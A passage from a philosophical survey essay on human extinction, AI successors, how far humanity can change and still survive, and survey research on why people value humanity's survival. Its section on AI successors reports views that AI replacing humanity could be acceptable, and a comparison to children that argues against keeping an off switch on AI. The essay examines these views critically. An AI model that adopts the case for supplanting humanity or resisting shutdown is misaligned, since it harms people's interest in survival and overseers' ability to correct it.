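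Fanciullo considers a reply based on what Parfit calls imprecise equality. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Survival and extinction might also be imprecisely equal when lives are slightly bad on balance. Fanciullo answers that survival must at some point become definitely worse than extinction, and that this point would be just as arbitrary.

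The difficulty is real, but it arises whenever two kinds of value conflict. A city that funds a concert hall instead of a clinic can't say exactly how many cases of bronchitis the music is worth, and we don't conclude that music is worthless. The view that only welfare counts has a similar problem even within a single life, since nobody knows how many pleasant evenings make up for a year of back pain. Fanciullo accepts that he has not shown the additional value to be unreal. He argues that we can't tell how much weight to give it, and that this should make us suspicious.

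One could also resist the claim that H is at most 2 by holding that humanity has great value, but only as long as its members' welfare is not negative on balance. One change from zero would then make survival no better than extinction, however large the value was before. When the alternative to survival is an empty future, this value would still make little practical difference, as Fanciullo says, because survival is already better whenever welfare is positive. It can make a large difference when the alternative is a successor. If human welfare would be 100, machine welfare 150 and humanity's own value 80, then survival is worth 180 and replacement 150. However, this view implies that one slightly worse life could wipe out all 80 at once, which is hard to believe.

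Fanciullo compares human survival with a future that contains nobody. He prefers the view that only the welfare of future lives counts. If that view also covers artificial lives, it favours the machines by 150 to 100 on the same numbers. Anyone who accepts his argument but wants to resist Shiller's has to deny either that the machines would have such good lives or that the change would require little sacrifice.

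### The dispute over AI successors

Some people who work on artificial intelligence now publicly defend the idea of AI replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Wall Street Journal essayist in 2025 that he doesn't think "there's anything sacred about human DNA". According to excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he added that our extinction would be acceptable if we were holding the universe back from being its best. He compares AI systems to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved.

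Most opponents of replacement could agree with him about DNA, since a genome on a disc is not what they want to save. The comparison with children is more important to his case, but it is incomplete, because parents who accept that their children will outlive them don't usually accept that their children may get rid of them.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Someone could accept this idea and still oppose every AI system that anyone is likely to build, if they thought none would be worthy.

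It is uncertain how many people hold such views. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the same essayist that these people are few but have great influence. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions of his profession, not survey results.

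In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why the belief that AI ought to replace us spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and this conflicts uncomfortably with their wish to think of themselves as good. The belief removes the discomfort by letting them see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as progress. Older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty and the worthy habit of extending moral concern to new groups, make the belief easier to accept.

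Kulveit thinks the belief is false and dangerous, but his explanation doesn't show this, and he doesn't claim that it does. People can believe something true because it comforts them. Shiller explains his opponents' views in much the same way, saying that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally resist his conclusion. Both explanations may be correct, and they give each side a reason to recheck its arguments, but those arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

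The AI Frontiers commentary presents utilitarians as a greater concern than people like Sutton. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, whichever beings have it. If machines could turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than we turn food into happiness, total utilitarianism would require giving the machines all resources. Philosophers have long used this kind of case, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such digital minds "super-beneficiaries" and discuss a compromise in which the digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. The commentary describes the human share as a terrarium, though 0.01 per cent of our galaxy's stars would be at least ten million stars. The more serious objection is therefore about who would be in charge.

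The commentary says that utilitarians at AI companies would probably risk human extinction if they had to choose between human survival and a vast amount of machine happiness. Its evidence for this is weak. It relies partly on friendships, marriages and shared houses, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also assumes that the public overwhelmingly rejects their outlook, which only surveys could establish.

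The commentary instead recommends "Eigenism", a numerical form of partiality that weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. It says that Eigenism does not recommend replacing humans, but that depends on the numbers. Suppose a human future contains 100 units of well-being and gets full weight, while a machine future contains 2,000 units and gets a tenth of the weight. The machine future still counts for more, by 200 to 100. In this example, any weight above a twentieth would favour replacement, and if machines could fill the galaxy, even a weight of one in a million might not be small enough to prevent it. Eigenism can rule out replacing humans only if it gives distant beings no weight, or if it treats our survival as something that no amount of happiness elsewhere can outweigh.

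### Two grounds for opposing replacement

Many people who oppose replacing humanity with machines object only because the machines might be worthless. They don't oppose replacement as such, and would drop their objection if they learned that the machines were conscious, loving and far happier than we are. Williams would presumably still have objected. Cohen's argument would also still count against replacement, though a large enough improvement might outweigh it.

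Kulveit complains that supporters of replacement blur a similar line. They defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if the kinds we are likely to get would be good. He warns that we understand consciousness too poorly to know what we would be destroying, which is a worry about the successor's value. He also says that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get us here, an objection that applies however good the successor is. But he allows that a much wiser humanity might eventually choose to hand over to a successor, so he does not seem to oppose replacement in all cases.

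A further objection concerns consent. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, and expects that replacement would happen through force or deception. Shiller excludes force and respects the right to have children, which makes his proposal less alarming but also much less likely to end in extinction. If 99 per cent of people chose to have artificial children and the rest went on having human ones, the human population would shrink and then perhaps grow again. Humanity would die out only if every community chose to stop having human children, or if someone prevented those that refused from having them.

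People who oppose replacement only because the successor might lack value still have a strong reason to delay it, because extinction can't be undone. Suppose the human future is worth 100, and the machine future is worth 300 if the machines are conscious and nothing if they are not. Replacing humanity now has the higher expected value if the chance that the machines are conscious is more than one in three. If the chance is one in two, replacement now is worth 150 on average. But if we waited and found out, we could hand over to the machines if they were conscious and carry on ourselves if they weren't, which would be worth 200 on average, minus any value lost by waiting. Waiting is therefore better unless it loses more than 50 or we have no hope of finding out. Someone like Shiller, who thinks each human generation takes up resources that happier beings could use, would count the delay as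 a real loss, while someone who values humanity for its own sake would see the years of waiting as good in themselves.

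## How much can humanity change and still survive?

Shiller imagines engineers building our successors from scratch, so there would be a day when the last human died and only machines were left. Humanity could also disappear without such a day, if each generation differed a little from its parents until people were as different from us as those machines. Some people who want to prevent extinction expect and welcome this gradual change. Ord, quoted in The American Scholar, thinks that reaching our full potential would probably turn us into "something beyond the humanity of today".

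Whether humanity would survive a change depends on what makes a later population count as humanity. One possible standard is resemblance, which requires that population to be enough like us. Another is descent, which requires it to have come from us in the right way.

### Resemblance and descent

Our grandchildren will almost certainly meet the standards of both descent and resemblance. The imagined creatures on a distant planet who match us gene for gene would meet only the standard of resemblance. If our descendants shrank to the size of rats and could no longer talk, they would meet only the standard of descent.

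Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, considers a standard that requires both descent and cultural continuity. It would count a new species descended from us as humanity if its members could still enjoy our culture, speak some of our languages and improve our technology.

Sauchelli argues that whether humanity has survived a change depends partly on what each of us is. Animalism holds that you are a living organism, while the psychological approach holds that you are a mind, which your body happens to support. Suppose the environment deteriorates so quickly that people can survive only by replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Sauchelli thinks an animalist would have to call this extinction, because the organisms would not survive the procedure. He expects many people who worry about existential risk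 to disagree, which suggests that they think of us as minds.

If we can't survive without continuous memories, as the psychological approach claims, then an event that erased everyone's memories would count as an existential risk, even if it harmed nobody physically. Perhaps each of us would be gone. But the people left behind could learn to talk again and raise children, so it is much more natural to say that humanity had survived a disaster. What a person needs to survive may therefore differ from what humanity needs.

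### A hundred small changes

Suppose we list a hundred traits that matter to us, such as laughing, burying the dead and looking after the old. The people alive now are generation 0. Each later generation loses one of these traits and gains a new one, which its descendants keep. Neighbouring generations share 99 traits, so parents and children get on about as well as they do today. If sixty shared traits are enough for resemblance, generation 40 is the last to resemble us. Generation 100, perhaps 2,500 years from now, has none of the traits on our list.

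| Generation | Traits shared with generation 0 | Traits shared with generation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

If we measure resemblance against generation 0, humanity still exists in generation 40 and has ended by generation 41. Nobody alive at the time would notice, because the change is no bigger than in any other generation. We could choose another threshold, or reasonably reply that "humanity" is vague, like "forest", and has no exact end.

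Choosing whose traits should be the model is harder. Generation 50 has too few of our traits to count as humanity, but it has enough of generation 20's. We accept the people of generation 20 as humanity, yet they would say that humanity still existed long after we would say it had ended. To defend our answer over theirs, we would have to explain why the people who happen to be alive now should set the standard for everyone later. We could instead require each generation to resemble only the one before, but then every generation counts as humanity, even generation 100, which shares none of the listed traits with us.

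On the descent standard, generation 100 is humanity because an unbroken line of parents and children connects it with us. This standard needs no threshold for how much people can change, but it requires that each generation descend from the last "in the right way", and that phrase is vague. Birth obviously counts, and editing one gene in an embryo probably does too. It is harder to say the same of an embryo with mostly artificial DNA, or of a computer that learned everything it knows from people.

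Descent alone is also too broad a test of survival. A similar unbroken line connects us with fish that lived nearly 400 million years ago, and few people would say that our existence means those fish have survived.

### Parfit on personal survival

A woman of eighty may remember nothing about being eight and have none of her childhood ambitions, yet we call her the same person. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) explains such cases with two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. It comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of these links. If the woman remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being eight, she is continuous with her eight-year-old self even if she no longer remembers being eight.

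Parfit imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and characters slowly change. They could call themselves immortal, because each stage of their lives is connected to the next. He thinks they would do better to use "I" only for times to which they are closely connected and to speak of "an earlier self" for the rest. Otherwise, someone who heard "I spent a century at sea" couldn't assume that the speaker remembered the sea. He lets each speaker decide where one self ends and the next begins, and says that two speakers could decide differently without either being mistaken.

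Parfit (1973) calls views of this kind Complex, because on them identity consists of more specific facts that are matters of degree. On the Simple view, identity is a further fact that holds completely or not at all.

Generations have similar connections. Children remember what their grandparents told them, finish what their parents began and keep many of their habits. We have hardly any such links with the people who painted the Lascaux caves, but a chain of overlapping lives joins us to them. In the series of a hundred changes, generation 10 would be closely connected with us, while generation 100 would be continuous with us but barely connected.

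If Parfit's view applies to populations, then once we know how much generation 100 has inherited from us and how, there is no further fact about whether humanity has "really" survived. "Humanity survived" and "humanity gave way to its descendants" would describe the same outcome. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose unity he considers a matter of degree.

In one respect the account suits populations better than people, because peoples have always split up and merged, while Parfit had to invent beings that divide and fuse. In his example of fusion, a Labour voter who hates red hair combines with a Conservative who loves it, and the result is a floating voter who doesn't care about hair colour. He says that only very self-satisfied people would regard such changes as death. A humanity that merged with another intelligent species on equal terms might likewise have changed without dying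 out. The proportions matter, though, since the Neanderthals interbred with modern humans and are still considered extinct, having left only a small share of our DNA.

The philosopher Adam Morton also says that concern for our species' descendants is rather like concern about personal identity, in *Should we Colonize Other Planets?* (2018), and he develops the idea in a post called *Species identity*. He thinks our two main reasons to promote the interests of future humans are that they will see the world much as we do and that they will identify with us as we do with them. He then imagines descendants who torture children as an art form and consider us too primitive to be their kind. He thinks that if they had a rival species that shared our values, we should help the rival.

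This example proves less than it seems to, because if our own grandchildren tortured children, we would try to stop them without concluding that they weren't our grandchildren. A fairer test would be descendants whose interests were harmless but baffling, such as people who spent their lives memorising random numbers. Many of us would be disappointed in them, but few would side with strangers against them.

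Morton adds that more advanced beings might reject some of our values after thinking about them more carefully, and that we should then let them use their better judgement. This seems right, but it makes resemblance difficult to measure, because descendants who abandon one of our values may have either improved on us or lost something important.

### Where people and populations differ

A population doesn't literally remember anything. A granddaughter who knows her grandmother's stories about the war remembers the stories rather than the war. Parfit defines a wider kind of memory, "q-memory", in which one person could remember another's experiences from the inside. Human parents can't pass on q-memories of their lives to their children, but uploads might be able to pass on theirs.

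People usually fear death partly because they will have no more experiences. None of us expects to have the experiences of generation 100, however much it resembles us, so a slow change in later generations does not take away anyone's own future. Parents who edit an embryo's genes also have a different responsibility from a man who gives up his own ambitions to enter a monastery, because they are choosing for someone else.

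In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a scanner that records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, while another machine on Mars uses the information to build an exact replica from new matter. He argues that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. If the scanner did this to everyone on Earth, many people would say that eight billion people had died. Even so, it would be strange to say that humanity had ended, because the people on Mars would speak our languages, love our children and maintain our institutions.

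*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* uses Parfit's ideas against people who hope to become posthuman. It argues that the usual reason for wanting this makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond physical or psychological patterns, while the usual reason for thinking it possible makes sense only if identity consists of such patterns. There may be a similar tension for humanity. If humanity's survival depends only on how much carries over, it could survive enormous changes, but we would learn little from its survival about whether anything we love was still there.

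### Are machines our descendants?

Robin Hanson believes that our descendants need not be biological. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but Hanson says that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. He argues that we are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things we care about, such as laughter, friendship, music and law, and that those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on to the systems they help to build. He concludes that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants".

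He then argues that we should treat them as descendants. Natural selection generally favours creatures that are wary of existing rivals but indulge their own descendants, including very different ones. He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to ban space travel because people living in space might one day outnumber and kill those on Earth. Taking sides may make sense once both groups exist, but for now the people of space are only some of our possible descendants.

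An obvious objection is that this uses the word "descendants" too broadly. Hanson answers in the blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he is using a technical term from the general theory of selection, which includes evolution through DNA as a special case. He accepts that your descendants then also include pebbles you kick, a novel you write and the authors it influences, though most are not very valuable ones. A reader replies that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way.

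Another reader objects that calling something a descendant doesn't tell us whether we should care about it, and this objection matters more than the dispute about the word. People don't love their children because the children satisfy a definition. If "descendant" includes pebbles, being a descendant is no reason for special concern, and any reason must come from something else. Hanson partly accepts this, since he thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Two of these conditions could count against AI, since machines might inherit little from us or push our grandchildren aside.

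The appeal to natural selection is no stronger. Selection favours a man who fathers two hundred children and never sees them, but that doesn't give other men a reason to copy him.

Treating descent as a matter of degree would improve Hanson's argument. A successor would be more our descendant the more of our "genes", including our culture, it inherited. Parents already care about this. Women are selective about who fathers their children, and men often want to know that a child is theirs. Machines would hardly be our descendants if AI developers simply chose the values that were easiest to build in. If the machines took their values from a few powerful people, they would be much more those people's descendants than everyone else's.

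This brings descent close to Parfit's connectedness, because both depend on how much carries over. However, a descendant who inherits only a small share can still count as an heir. On average, you pass on half of your DNA to a child and a sixteenth to a great-great-grandchild. The rest of their DNA comes from other people, so the human population as a whole inherits all its DNA from earlier humans, apart from new mutations. A machine population, by contrast, could get most of its traits from outside humanity.

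### Evolving and being displaced

Some opponents of replacing humanity accept gradual improvement. They compare two stories about chimpanzees. In one, chimpanzees slowly evolve into us (in fact, both species evolved from an earlier ape). In the other, chimpanzees keep llamas for food, and the llamas become wise and kind, eventually sterilise the chimpanzees without violence, and take over the planet. Even if the llamas were as good as we are, the second story seems much worse from the chimpanzees' point of view.

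The stories differ in several ways. The llamas are not the chimpanzees' offspring, and they also prevent the chimpanzees from having any. If the chimpanzees had chosen to have no more young, as people do in Shiller's proposal, much of the horror would disappear, though some would remain for anyone who wants grandchildren of their own. Hanson's kind of descent would not remove the horror of the original version either. If the llamas had learned all their kindness from the chimpanzees, sterilising the chimpanzees would be no better, and perhaps a little worse.

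### Enhancement as a road to extinction

Genetic enhancement could turn our descendants into a different species, without any outside successor replacing us. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, explains that heritable changes could add up until the modified population could no longer have children with unmodified people. He then asks whether we might have a duty to bring this about.

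Rueda starts from Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Most people want humanity to have descendants. If we apply the principle to humanity as a whole, it seems that we should create the best descendants we can. If posthuman lives would be much better than ours, those descendants should be posthuman, even if the human line ends. In his example, posthuman lives have twice the average welfare of human ones, so six billion of them would contain more welfare than ten billion of ours.

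He raises three objections to this supposed duty:

- **Replacement.** The transition would be gradual and large parts of the population would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with deep inequality or violence. A supporter could say that a mixed world is still better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that the aim was to replace human existence completely.
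- **Justice between generations.** People living before the change would pay for it, and research animals would suffer for it, while posthumans got most of the benefit. Enhanced humans would gain something along the way, but an asteroid or a nuclear war might prevent posthumans from ever existing.
- **Alignment.** We don't know what posthumans would value. Bostrom thinks we can defend posthuman abilities by reference to what we already value, such as intelligence and health. But he also says that we can no more imagine those abilities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours.

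Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied too and seek their own extinction to make way for something even better. He concludes that we have no duty to become extinct in this way and good reasons not to try.

His first two objections concern the burdens of making the change. They would lose much of their force if those burdens were small and everyone wanted the change, and they do not show that the end of humanity would itself be a loss. The alignment objection is more fundamental, but it also makes planning for our ordinary descendants harder, because we can't predict their values either.

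Rueda leaves open the possibility that even if people reject radical enhancement, moderate improvements could produce another species in the very long run. This is the case most like the series of a hundred changes. A parent who chooses an embryo with a healthier heart doesn't intend to end *Homo sapiens*, but Rueda thinks anyone who cares about the far future has to consider that result.

### Traits that survived every past change

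Much of human life stayed the same as people moved from foraging to farming and industry. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala points out that people everywhere still tell stories, joke, gossip, mourn, marry and make music. He thinks these human universals lasted because our bodies, minds and surroundings limited what we could become, and he expects technology to remove those limits.

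His model is a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to do anything except multiply, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, they had shrunk from 4,500 chemical letters to 220.

Sotala describes several similar ways people might lose their traits. They could link their brains until there were no separate persons. In a scenario he takes from Bostrom, they could hand over arithmetic, conversation and finally all decisions to computer programs, until they had no conscious experience left. If they became uploads, employers could copy the best workers, and those who spent no time on friendship or dancing would multiply. People who refused to change would lose to those who accepted the changes.

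Unlike RNA in a dish, people can notice what they are losing and make rules to protect it. One reader of the essay replied that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. Wealth has freed many people from the struggle for food, and they have spent much of their free time on stories and music. Sotala could answer that selection takes time, since cave fish may need a few thousand years to lose their sight. Bostrom has suggested a single world authority able to control evolution, but Sotala doubts it would succeed. Still, Sotala's claim that the outcome seems inevitable is much stronger than his evidence, which shows only that traits can disappear once nothing maintains them.

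### Consent, pace and reversibility

One way to distinguish acceptable change from loss is to ask whether people agreed to the change. Lack of consent explains much of what is wrong with the llamas. But agreeing to every step is not enough. In one of Sotala's examples, a person who can edit her own desires has a bad day and makes herself slightly happier. Permanent bliss now seems less repellent to her, so she makes another small change, and she ends up perfectly satisfied and doing nothing. Likewise, in the series of a hundred changes, each generation might approve of the next, even though generation 0 would have been appalled by generation 100. Consent is also not always necessary for a change to be acceptable, as with the shift from Latin to French, which nobody asked Latin speakers to approve.

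Slow change lets parents and children share most of their lives and gives people time to notice mistakes. But a slow series of changes can end in the same place as a fast one. Some people who prefer the chimpanzees' evolution to the llamas' takeover also admit that they might accept a perfect computer simulation that ran our future evolution at enormous speed, provided that everyone along the way really lived their life. If so, they care more that each generation exists and leads to the next than about how many years it takes.

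Reversibility matters because we may be wrong about what is worth keeping. If people could restore a lost trait, they could try living without it. But someone would also have to want it back, and the blissful woman never will, even though she could perhaps undo every change she made. Irreversible changes are not always losses either. We can't turn ourselves back into *Homo erectus*, and hardly anyone regrets that.

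A better safeguard might be to ensure that some communities decline each change. Their members could compare the two ways of living and warn the others, and humanity would survive among them by both resemblance and descent, whatever happened to everyone else. But they would need enough land and power to carry on beside far more capable neighbours, and Sotala expects unmodified people to lose the competition with modified ones.

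## What people say they care about: survey and laboratory evidence

Philosophers who write about human survival often make claims about what most people would think or feel about it, and surveys and experiments can test these claims. Finneron-Burns chose the features in her definition partly because many people consider them unique and valuable. Scheffler conjectured that most of us would be dismayed to learn that an asteroid would destroy the Earth soon after our deaths.

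### Extinction and near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but he expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction on about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and Oxford students. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would.

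For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues left the cause of the catastrophe open and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said which was worse, the step from no deaths to 80 per cent or the step from 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers describe people who choose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

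Each participant read one of five versions:

- The control version describes the three outcomes and says nothing more.
- In the zebra version, the catastrophes kill 80 or 100 per cent of zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilisation version, they leave 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children.
- The reminder version is the control version with a note asking people to consider the long-term consequences. It points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future.
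- In the utopia version, humanity has a very long future if it survives, without war, crime or depression. This happens even after the smaller catastrophe, once the population has recovered.

The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers a separate group of 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues gave this group and the students only two of the versions.

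| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they aren't prompted further. In the two public samples, every other version raised the figure by a statistically significant amount, except sterilisation in the United States. The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the three outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who read the control version. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of the population to survive, grieving in a ruined world.

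### Victims, species and the future

People who read the control version seem to have thought mainly about the victims. If only the number of deaths matters, a catastrophe that kills four people in five is four-fifths as bad as extinction. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe killed nobody.

The zebra version gives some support to the biological answer. Zebras have no science or literature, so people who thought it much worse to lose the last fifth of them probably cared about the species itself, or about its place in nature. Some of them may feel the same way about *Homo sapiens*. Nobody had to choose between zebras and humans, so the result does not show that people would rather save zebras.

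The loss of the species cannot explain why the British figure rose from 23 per cent in the control version to 50 per cent with the reminder and 77 per cent with the utopia, though, because *Homo sapiens* dies out just as completely in all three. Many people therefore seem to value survival largely for the future it makes possible, and to value it more if that future is good. Similarly, the better the first group of Americans expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51). This fits the view that flourishing is one of the features that give humanity value.

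Participants who get the utopia version also read that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which the reminder does not mention. Some of them may have been reacting to the loss of culture rather than the loss of happiness, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also has no version in which humanity leaves a successor. When everyone dies, the species, its cultures, its feelings and its abilities disappear together, so a person who cares only about human DNA could give the same answers as someone who cares only about science.

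In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the article, Schubert concludes that people's views on extinction may be unstable, because small changes in wording made such a difference. He suggests that the questions are hard and most people haven't thought about them much. Schubert and colleagues list among their funders the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which have an interest in the subject. However, the researchers registered the two largest studies in advance and published their data.

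### Reasons and priorities

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys that asked people whether human extinction would be bad, and why. The samples were 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, said it would be neither.

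The first American group also rated a list of possible reasons, giving the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first reason fits both the capacity view and Knutzen's idea of unfinished business. The second could support almost any definition, since the duty might be owed to future humans or to whoever comes after us. The third is about the victims again, although people on average considered even a painless extinction bad.

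People gave extinction a higher priority when asked about it alone than when ranking it against other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When they asked the later American group to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. In another study, a short course in weighing the size of a risk against its probability did not change how people prioritised extinction.

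These surveys defined extinction as a future in which "no human being will ever live anymore". Participants had no way to say whether uploads or conscious machines would make that future less bad, so we cannot infer from their answers what they thought humanity was.

### Two senses of being human

Psychologists who study what people consider human have mostly looked at how we see other individuals and groups. In the 2006 review *Dehumanization*, Haslam argues that "human" has two ordinary senses. One refers to uniquely human features, which separate us from other animals and include language, higher reasoning, self-control and moral sensibility. The other refers to features of human nature, which are typical of people or central to our idea of them, whether or not other animals have them. Curiosity might be part of human nature in this sense, just as wings are central to our idea of a bird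 even though other creatures have them.

In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an account of the research by Haslam's own group, says that human nature in this sense includes warmth, emotion, openness and desire. The uniquely human traits were mostly refinement, civility and rationality. *More human than you* (Haslam et al., 2005) reports that people saw only the human nature traits as part of a person's essence. The emotional answer is therefore close to the ordinary idea of human nature, and the part of the capacity answer that concerns reason and morality is close to the ordinary idea of what is uniquely human.

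Haslam connects each sense with a different way of denying that people are fully human. Denying someone the uniquely human features means treating them as an animal, and denying them human nature means treating them as an object or a machine. If he is right, people might see the contented victims of the virus as less than human because they lack the uniquely human features, and a civilisation of unfeeling machines as less than human because it lacks human nature.

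In the studies Haslam reviews, people thought that animals share our basic emotions but that only humans have certain more refined ones. They believed these refined emotions appear later in childhood, involve more thought and reveal more about a person's morals. The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues found that people attribute more of these emotions to their own group than to outsiders. Defining humanity by refined emotion therefore means using a standard that people tend to apply unfairly.

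Most of this research took place in Western countries. *Attributing Human Uniqueness and Human Nature to Cultural Groups* is an exception. Anglo-Australian and ethnic Chinese participants (200 in the first study and 151 in the second) judged the values, traits and emotions of Australians and Chinese people. They credited one group with more of one kind of humanness and the other group with more of another kind, so neither nationality was seen as simply more human.

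### Reading about AI or about trees

The traits that seem distinctively human depend on what we compare humans with, and people now compare themselves with machines as well as animals. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether the comparison with machines changes people's idea of being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed ten attributes that we share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as feeling love, being moral, having culture and having a sense of humour. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the gap between humans and AI seemed much larger on the second list.

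Half of about 800 other people then read an article about advances in AI, and the other half read one about the remarkable features of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Santoro and Monin had also expected lower ratings for logic and the other shared attributes, but didn't find them. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

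This evidence does not favour any one of the four answers over the others. News about AI made emotion, culture and morality seem more essential, but people still thought reason was part of being human. They also rated what is essential to humans, which is different from what is worth preserving. Someone might rate "being spiritual" as essential and still wish there were less religion in the world.

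The results may also be out of date. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. The researchers ask whether people who now use such systems every day still feel threatened by them.

Other research suggests that contact with AI can have different effects. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when people see a humanlike mind in a machine with social and emotional abilities, their opinion of actual people drops closer to their opinion of machines, and they treat people worse. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, also studied which attributes people consider uniquely human and found no single effect. If reading one article can change which attributes people call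 essential, a survey-based definition may depend on recent news.

### Losing a conscience

Philosophers and psychologists have also asked which changes would turn someone into a different person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who has a car accident and needs a partial brain transplant. In one version his mind is unaffected. In the others he loses the ability to recognise objects, the memories of his own life, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the man was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

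The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unaffected and 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It was 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. In a second study, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much this would change a person, from 0 to 100 per cent. The average was 61 per cent for moral traits, 52 for personality traits, 40 for desires, 39 for memories and 38 for perception. Forgetting how to ride a bicycle was among the changes rated lowest.

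The finding seems robust. Feldman and Wong successfully replicated it in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online record of repeated experiments. Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* reports that Strohminger and Nichols later went beyond hypothetical cases and again found that kindness, loyalty and other moral traits mattered most. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) report that people in different cultures see a person's "true self" as morally good. But *Investigating the Moral Self* found that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less special weight, and sometimes none.

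These results may support Ord's definition of humanity by its response to moral reasons. They fit an emotion-based definition nearly as well, because empathy was one of the moral traits and some participants said that Jim had lost both his conscience and his ability to feel for others. The results are clearer evidence against treating memory as the most important link between a person's past and future.

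Participants in these studies thought that even improvement could change who someone is. They said that a pill to remove psychopathy would change someone by 74 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for a pill to remove empathy. *Investigating the Moral Self* found that becoming better and becoming worse both disrupt identity more than losing one's memory does. If people judged humanity in the same way, they might be delighted by a future population without cruelty but say that it was no longer us.

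Even a total loss of conscience scored only a little above 4, the neutral point on the scale. People also often say that someone has become "a different person" without meaning it literally. If a friend comes back from the army a different man, we still expect him to repay the money he borrowed before he left.

A judgement about Jim may also not apply to humanity. Jim's neighbours still have consciences and can remember what he was like. If everyone lost their conscience, nobody would be left to miss it, which might make the loss seem greater. But people might still recognise a heartless population as humanity because its members had human parents.

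### Philosophers and the question of successors

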